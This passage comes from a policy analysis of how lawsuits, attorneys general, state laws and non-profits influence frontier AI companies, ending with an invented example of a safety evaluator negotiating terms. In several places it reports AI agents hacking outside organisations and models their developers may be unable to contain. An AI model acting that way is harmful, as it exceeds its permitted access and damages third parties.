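| Safety comes before profit | Directors balance the mission with shareholders' interests | Granted for safety and security decisions only |
| Investors' profits stay capped | Ordinary shares with no cap | Refused |
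| The charity's assets go to an independent charity | OpenAI's own non-profit receives shares | Refused; OpenAI's non-profit received 26 per cent of the company, then worth about $130 billion |
| The non-profit has an independent board | No specific promise | Mostly refused; only two directors have to stay off the company's board |

California also obtained continuing oversight. OpenAI's non-profit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a move out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at the non-profit's expense. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. Neither side can end the agreement alone.

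The notice period gives the attorney general time to go to court, but no automatic veto. The agreement sets no fine for a breach, so a judge in San Francisco would have to decide the consequences. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics saw many gaps in the deal. Still, these terms are much harder for OpenAI to change than a voluntary policy that its own board can rewrite.

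### Who changed OpenAI's mind?

The attorneys general probably had the most influence. The Delaware Department of Justice says OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. Officials have a reason to claim credit, but OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, also cited discussions with both offices when he announced the change. The attorneys general could have challenged the restructuring in court, and even a delay might have cost OpenAI part of its $40 billion.

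Taylor also said OpenAI had listened to civic leaders, so the coalitions deserve some of the credit. They gave the officials legal arguments and made it politically harder to approve the original plan. In Frooman's terms, the coalitions had little that OpenAI needed, so they went to an ally that could withhold something OpenAI did need. But they did not start Delaware's review, which Jennings opened in October 2024 in response to news of the restructuring, six months before the April petition. Bonta's investigation also began well before the petition, since it had lasted a year and a half by October 2025, according to a statement that TipRanks republished.

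The officials themselves seem to have come up with the detailed terms on notice and meetings. Bonta also won a promise that OpenAI would stay in California, which matters more to the state's economy than to AI safety. The coalitions kept pressing for profit caps after May but did not get them.

Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and invested $38 million in it, was also suing the company, arguing that it had betrayed its charitable mission. In March 2025 the judge refused to block the restructuring while the case continued, but offered an early trial. According to Ruwitch (2026), Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to return up to $150 billion to the non-profit, Altman and Greg Brockman to be removed, and the for-profit business to be broken up.

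Musk lost his case against OpenAI on 18 May 2026. After three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that he had missed a three-year deadline for suing. It did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises (Fortune, 2026). The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

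Musk's lawsuit forced no change at OpenAI, but it may have influenced the company while it was pending. Keeping the non-profit in control made it easier for OpenAI to argue that it had not abandoned its mission. Musk's lawyer did not consider the final terms a success and accused the attorneys general of trying to "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

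### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models. The other plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint for all four groups.

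The case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs ask a court to stop unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- using AI systems to improve themselves repeatedly
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human abilities
- releasing powerful models that could cause a catastrophe
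- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to contain

The plaintiffs also call this conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms public health or interferes with the public's use of property. They cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

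The plaintiffs must first show that they have standing, the right to bring the case. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that the conduct they are challenging cost them money or property. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms from AI, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). That argument has a reasonable chance because California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can qualify if it spends staff time countering a practice that threatens its mission. The spending must be separate from the cost of the lawsuit, so the groups will need records of what they did and why.

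The remedy sought, a halt to all new models, is a bigger obstacle. The claim about hacking is probably the strongest, because AI models have already broken into real computer systems. But a judge who accepted it could order better containment of AI agents without stopping all new models. The case for a complete halt depends much more on harm that has not happened yet, and judges may consider that a question for legislators. Amodei's estimate is evidence that the company knew about the risk, but does not prove that a particular model will cause a catastrophe.

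Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond. None had filed a response in court by 13 November. Bot Mutiny cites a CBS News report on another lawsuit, which accuses the four companies other than Meta of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. If that claim succeeded, companies might become more cautious about the joint pauses that campaigners want.

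### State and private suits over harm to users

Lawsuits alleging that a chatbot harmed someone face fewer of these obstacles, because the plaintiffs can point to a particular injury. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their law firm, Edelson (2026), describes the case as the first wrongful-death suit against the company. Seven more complaints followed in California that November, according to Tech Policy Press.

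OpenAI said on the day the Raines sued that it would introduce parental controls, and it launched them about a month later. The timing suggests that the suit at least sped up the work. But OpenAI had also been consulting experts about these controls. In early September, Bonta and Jennings wrote to the company about child safety while they were reviewing its restructuring. OpenAI needed their approval, so it had good reason to act quickly.

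Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, made a larger concession after several families sued. In October 2025, it announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, even though those conversations were its main product. The company also mentioned news reports and questions from regulators, so the lawsuits were probably only one reason for the change.

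In June 2026, Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general accuses the company of deceptive business practices and creating a public nuisance, and wants to hold Altman personally liable. Altman ordinarily approves releases, though the foundation's safety committee can halt them. Personal liability could therefore change a release decision even when the company can easily afford a fine.

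On 28 September Florida asked the court for a temporary order against OpenAI while the case continues. The order would stop the company from developing new models without independent safeguards and bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT. Florida also wants to restrict features that make the chatbot seem human, such as its use of "I" (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). In the motion, Florida cites OpenAI's own calls for regulation, arguing that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

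OpenAI responded to Florida's motion by pointing out that it had already paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it had announced the pause on the previous Friday. Florida filed on Monday, so the motion did not cause the pause. The June lawsuit may have added to the pressure, but OpenAI was also dealing with AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The motion was still pending in mid-November.

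Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. They want money and changes to the product, and some also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that the models share human values. OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted rules for the whole industry.

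OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August, two months after Florida sued and two months before the eight states did. Florida's suit and the many private cases may have influenced the launch, but the October suits could have done so only if OpenAI had expected them.

### What a legal case adds

An expert council can ask a company why it ignored a warning, but the company may refuse to answer. In a lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Edelson, which represents the plaintiffs in the cases over a mass shooting in Canada, says the complaints allege that OpenAI's leaders overruled a recommendation to alert the police about the shooter. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert them, and Altman apologised shortly before the plaintiffs sued. Internal messages obtained through the lawsuits could show who made the decision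 and what they knew.

Regulators can demand documents before they sue. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for records of safety incidents. An outside group cannot issue such a demand, but it can tell a regulator which records to ask for.

Courts also set deadlines, so a company cannot put off answering indefinitely. They can impose penalties large enough to affect its decisions. The eight states want up to $50,000 per violation, according to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026). If a court found 20,000 violations and imposed the maximum for each, OpenAI would owe $1 billion, so how a court counts violations can matter more than the size of each fine.

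### Delay, cost and the choice of target

Legal cases often move more slowly than AI development. Musk first sued in early 2024, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model. By the verdict in May 2026, the company had released GPT-5.5, and the court had still not decided whether the restructuring broke any promise. A temporary order can stop conduct sooner, but a judge who has not heard all the evidence will be reluctant to grant one that costs a company billions of dollars.

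Musk could afford to litigate for two years and lose. Most non-profits can't, and a lawsuit exposes them to demands for their documents, as OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics showed. Families seeking damages can often find a lawyer who is paid only if they win, but the November plaintiffs have no large award to share with their lawyers, because private plaintiffs cannot collect damages under the Unfair Competition Law.

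Even a successful case may bind only one company. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by nearly every state. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reported that the measures did not apply to Meta's competitors, but that Meta quickly urged them to adopt similar ones. Like Citigroup, Meta wanted its rivals to accept the same costs.

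The influence that attorneys general had over OpenAI's restructuring would be especially hard to repeat at another company. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general could have used charity law to control its stock market listing in the same way. Outside groups would need a different law and probably stronger evidence of harm.

Outside groups also need an attorney general who shares their priorities. Seven of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October have Republican attorneys general (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026), whereas 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. A group worried about AI takeover may have an attorney general who cares much more about harm to teenagers. Including both issues in one case can help, but the attorney general may settle for better parental controls and drop the demand about self-improving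 models.

### How SB 53 and the RAISE Act help outsiders

Outside groups need facts before they can persuade an official to investigate. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, provides some of them. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report on each new frontier model when they release it. The report must summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about these risks.

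In February 2026, the Midas Project used these disclosures to allege that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that the company's framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework required the extra safeguards only when a model could also act independently for long periods. Before SB 53, the dispute would have been about a voluntary promise. Now the attorney general can sue for a fine, but the Midas Project cannot, so it depends on the attorney general to act.

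California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, generally gives developers 72 hours to report. It also requires them to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

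Outsiders will see much less than officials do. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the emergency services office will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. The definition of an incident is also fairly narrow. For example, the category for losing control of a model covers only cases that cause death or injury, so a company might not have to report an AI agent that hacked a business without hurting anyone. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, so researchers who discover one have an official place to send their evidence.

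Employees may be able to fill some of the gaps. SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing staff who manage critical safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Employees who face retaliation can sue and recover legal fees if they win. The RAISE Act has no equivalent section, although New York's general labour law protects some whistleblowers.

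SB 53 protects only employees who assess, manage or address these risks, so an engineer on another team may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It also does not specifically protect an employee who goes straight to a journalist or a campaign group. An outside group can help most by finding the employee a lawyer before they disclose anything.

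## Should an organisation cooperate, campaign or do both?

Outside organisations have to choose how closely to work with a company, because a group that finds lawyers for a company's whistleblowers is unlikely to be invited to test that company's next model. People who want much the same safeguards often disagree about this choice. Some cooperate because they learn more that way and can get problems fixed, while others campaign because they think a company makes expensive changes only when refusing would do it more harm.

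### The case for cooperation

An outsider who works with a company learns things that a campaigner could not, and so can ask the company to correct mistakes that a campaigner wouldn't know about. For example, METR discovered that Anthropic had miscounted the answers to a staff survey only because it was reviewing the company's reports.

Cooperation also gives outsiders access to decision-makers before they have announced a plan, when it is still easy to change. It suits practical problems as well. If an evaluator shows engineers a way past a model's safeguards, the engineers can often block it within days, and the evaluator doesn't need to threaten the company.

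Jim Steyer, founder of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, has both worked with technology companies and campaigned against them. When he announced a joint project with OpenAI in January 2026, he argued that the industry's future depended on proper protections and on whether "the public trusts these platforms", according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. A company that wants to be trusted has a reason to accept protections from a group that parents already trust. In the earlier inequality, cooperation increases B, the company's gain from agreeing, rather than H, the penalty for refusing.

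People can support cooperation without believing that the companies mean well. If a company is going to release a model anyway, repairing a safeguard protects the people who use the model this year. A campaign for a pause might prevent much more harm, but it might also run for a decade and achieve nothing.

### The case for pressure

An evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement may be unable to disclose a danger it knows about. Campaigners can say whatever their evidence supports. They can also demand changes that a company would not make just to keep a helpful evaluator, such as giving up $1 billion in sales.

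Some critics think cooperation has done harm. After Sam Altman returned to OpenAI in November 2023, one writer on an online forum argued that safety advocates had spent tens of millions of dollars and nearly a decade on good relations with the company, hoping that board seats would give them influence. Another argued that such relationships had mainly helped AI companies train and sell bigger models. On this view, a friendly non-profit helps a company recruit worried researchers and reassure officials, then holds back criticism to keep its access.

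It is hard to know how much cooperation helped the companies grow. OpenAI could probably have grown without Open Philanthropy's grant, which was tiny compared with Microsoft's investment. There is better evidence that evaluators hold back, since METR has acknowledged avoiding comparisons between companies.

Critics also worry about who writes the rules. *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said he wanted large states to copy one another's AI laws until they amounted to a national standard. The laws he favours require companies to disclose more about catastrophic risks but create little new liability. A non-profit that helps draft such a law may get it passed sooner, but may also make a weak law look like the strongest available.

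Competition makes AI companies resist campaigns harder, because a delay does them more harm, but it may also make them more vulnerable. A company only a few weeks ahead of its rivals could lose that lead if a campaign prompted researchers to leave or held up a release, so even a small disruption might be a serious threat. Employees have come much closer than campaign groups to causing such a disruption.

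### Does a radical group help a moderate one?

Organisations in the same movement can take different approaches. In animal welfare, Compassion in World Farming works closely with food companies, while The Humane League runs pressure campaigns like those that won the cage-free pledges. A company might prefer to deal with the friendlier group, or it might decide that the whole movement is unreasonable.

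Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested how the public reacts. They ran two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate faction and another faction in the same movement. The researchers varied how radical the other faction was and kept the description of the moderate faction the same.

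Participants supported the moderates more when the other faction used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The moderates seemed less radical by comparison, so participants found it easier to identify with them. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

Later results are less consistent. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports experiments in which participants read fictional newspaper articles about two protests. In a British experiment about a university cutting its sustainable catering, with 485 people, a radical faction increased support for the moderates. In an American experiment about fracking, with 455 people, it reduced support for the radicals instead.

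A real protest also provides some evidence. Researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway for a week in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group. But every respondent lived through the same two weeks of news, so something else may have contributed.

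Radical tactics can make a cause less popular, even if they help moderate groups. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments in which people who learned about tactics such as blocking traffic or damaging property identified less with the movement and supported its cause less. Such tactics might still help a moderate group that is looking for members, but might not help one that needs voters to support a new law.

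None of these studies measured whether a company made concessions. Concessions cost a company money, whereas a member of the public can support a moderate group for free. The experiments are also a poor match for AI campaigns. These campaigns often make radical demands, such as a ban on superintelligence, but mostly use conventional tactics, such as letters and marches. In Simpson and colleagues' experiments, radical demands alone did not help the moderates.

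Baron and Diermeier's model of campaigns is a better guide to how companies respond. A firm gains little by settling with a moderate group if other groups keep attacking it, as Starbucks found. The moderate group's bargaining power therefore depends partly on whether its allies will accept the deal, and Common Sense Media's allies did not accept its deal with OpenAI.

### Common Sense Media and OpenAI

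Common Sense Media reviews films, games and apps for parents and rates AI products for their risks to children. It had an agreement with OpenAI to produce AI guidelines and teaching materials. In 2025 it also co-sponsored a Californian bill to restrict the chatbots children could use. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October and signed a narrower one, SB 243. The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids* quotes Jim Steyer, Common Sense Media's founder, calling the narrower law "basically a Nothing Burger".

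Steyer then tried to put the issue to voters. According to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*, his ballot measure would have gone further than the vetoed bill by sorting AI products for children into four risk levels and letting children sue if they were harmed. OpenAI filed a rival measure on 5 December 2025, which CalMatters (2026) described as largely reflecting existing law. According to Ballotpedia, each measure contained a clause that would cancel the other if the other won fewer votes.

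On 9 January 2026 the two organisations replaced their separate measures with a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, and OpenAI pledged $10 million to the effort. The table compares Steyer's original measure with the joint one and with Adam's Law, which California eventually passed.

| Provision | Steyer's measure, 2025 | Joint measure, January 2026 | Adam's Law, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
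| Families' right to sue | New right to sue for harm to children | No new right; the attorney general enforces the measure | Right to sue over some violations |
| Limits on children's access | Ban on products with "unacceptable risk", including some companion chatbots | Parental controls | Time limits and other settings that only a parent can change |
| Independent audits | Required | Required every year | Required |
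| Vote needed in the legislature to change it | Simple majority | Two-thirds | Simple majority |

Common Sense Media gained a wealthy ally and avoided an expensive fight against a rival measure. OpenAI also accepted requirements that went beyond existing law, including annual audits and a ban on advertising targeted at children. In return, Common Sense Media gave up its ban on the riskiest products. It also gave up the new right to sue, as Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported.

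OpenAI no longer faced the stricter measure, and it gained a partner whom parents trusted. Lehane told KQED that building trust was important for "the societal license to be able to operate". The company needed that trust while defending the lawsuits over users' deaths.

Other child-safety groups objected to both the terms and the way Steyer had reached them. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California wrote to lawmakers that the measure covered only "severe harms" and ignored emotional distress caused by chatbots. John Bennett, who runs CITED, complained that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI without the groups that had been lobbying alongside him. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports Bennett saying that campaigners usually start with an extremely strong proposal and use it to bargain with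 the legislature. Steyer had made his main concessions before that bargaining began.

On 12 February, Encode and the children's advocacy group Fairplay welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go ahead with the joint measure. "We cannot have industry writing its own rules," they wrote in a statement that Fairplay (2026) published. But OpenAI had not formally withdrawn the measure, and in March a coalition including the privacy group EPIC (2026) urged it to do so.

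OpenAI lost more goodwill that spring through a campaign committee called the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition. The committee asked child-safety groups to endorse its policy priorities, and some did not realise that OpenAI was funding the committee. At least two withdrew when they found out. The leader of one non-profit described "a very grimy feeling", according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a state filing dated 8 January, had named the company as a sponsor, but small charities would not normally check such a filing before answering an email.

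Meanwhile, Common Sense Media had returned to the legislature. Its *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026), issued on 26 March, endorsed a new bill later named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Neither ballot measure collected enough signatures. The California Secretary of State recorded Steyer's original as failed on 7 July and the joint one on 21 August.

California's Senate passed Adam's Law by 39 to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that Newsom signed it on 10 September, with OpenAI's support. The law restored families' right to sue over several kinds of violation, a right the joint measure had left out.

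OpenAI had not simply given in. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) described tense negotiations over the bill. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part, and Anthropic obtained an exemption because it does not allow users under 18.

Steyer's original measure probably helped persuade OpenAI to negotiate, since the company filed its own proposal a few weeks later and then offered to merge the two. Steyer had hoped from the start that the legislature would act instead, so he may have seen the joint measure partly as a way to hurry lawmakers along. But several of them were already working on stronger rules. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, had introduced language to strengthen it in response to OpenAI's first measure, his office said. The lawsuits and Adam Raine's death would have kept up the pressure anyway.

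The critics probably helped most by stopping the weaker joint measure from becoming the final settlement. If voters had approved it, lawmakers would have needed a two-thirds majority to strengthen it. They reached that majority easily for Adam's Law, but they might not have tried to change the measure so soon after a public vote. Cooperation and pressure both seem to have helped, although the groups had not planned to combine them and the dispute damaged trust between them. Steyer could have avoided some of that damage by agreeing with his allies beforehand which provisions he would not trade away.

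### How a non-profit can decide

A non-profit with an offer from an AI company can work through the decision in five steps.

1. *Name the company decision it wants to change.* "Make AI safer" is too vague, because almost anything the company does could count as success.
2. *Estimate what the change would cost the company.* Even a rough figure shows whether the demand is more like correcting a report or delaying a release.
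3. *State what the non-profit can withhold.* This might be its expertise, its name or its silence, and it is worth only as much as the company would lose without it.
4. *Settle publication, payment and exit terms before work starts.* Once the non-profit has hired staff for the project, it will find it much harder to refuse bad terms.
5. *Set a date and a test for leaving.* Without them, there will always be a reason to stay for one more model.

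Cooperation will probably work if the change is easy for the company to make and the company lacks the knowledge to make it. If the change is difficult or expensive, the organisation also needs a way to make refusal damaging to the company, or an ally who can do so. An organisation can cooperate and campaign at the same time, but the company will share less if it expects its secrets to be made public. It is usually easier to split the roles between separate organisations, with an evaluator publishing what it can and campaigners using what it publishes.

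### An invented example

Suppose a non-profit called Lantern tests whether AI models will help people hack into computers. It has ten staff and an annual budget of $2 million. An AI company offers it $900,000 to test four unreleased models over the next year, on condition that all the results stay confidential.

Lantern would most like the company to delay each release until it has fixed every serious weakness Lantern finds. Lantern expects to find a serious weakness in two of the four models. If each takes two weeks to fix and a week's delay costs the company $3 million, the delays would cost it $12 million a year. Lantern could instead ask the company to publish a short notice with each model stating how many serious weaknesses remain, without details that would help an attacker. Lantern estimates that the notices would cost $500,000 a year in staff time and lost sales.

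Lantern can withhold its tests. After fees, the company values Lantern's tests at $4 million a year and another evaluator's at $3 million, so losing Lantern would cost it $1 million a year. That is enough to make the company agree to the notices but far too little to make it agree to the delays. Lantern therefore makes the notices its condition for taking the work and leaves campaigners and regulators to demand the delays. It will still report weaknesses early, since the company may choose to fix them before release.

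The confidentiality condition has to change, so Lantern asks for the right to publish its conclusions after each release without the company's approval, though the company may remove details that would help attackers. Lantern also insists on staying free to test and criticise the company's public products, to warn the authorities about an urgent danger, and to say publicly why if it ends the contract.

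The $900,000 fee is also a problem because it is 45 per cent of Lantern's budget. Lantern offers to test two models instead of four for $450,000, paid in advance whatever the results. It could then lose the contract without dismissing half its staff. Testing fewer models halves the other figures too, but the notices are still worth requesting, and Lantern still could not obtain the delays.

Lantern will review the arrangement after the second model or 12 months, whichever comes first. To measure its influence, Lantern asks the company to give a lawyer a sealed list of the weaknesses it already knows about before reading each Lantern report. Suppose Lantern reports 12 weaknesses over the year, the sealed lists show that the company already knew about seven, and the company fixes four of the other five. Lantern can reasonably take credit for about four repairs, though the company might eventually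 have found some of those weaknesses itself.

Lantern decides in advance to stay only if it can count at least three such repairs and the company has published both notices. If the company fixes eight of the 12 weaknesses but seven of those eight were already on its lists, Lantern leaves, because only one repair counts. A board member who is not involved in the testing makes the decision, so that the testers' ties to the company do not influence it.

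If the company rejects the publication terms at the outset, Lantern turns down the money. It can still test each model after release and send the company its findings a few weeks before publishing them. It will learn less, and later, but anyone campaigning for a delay can use everything it finds.
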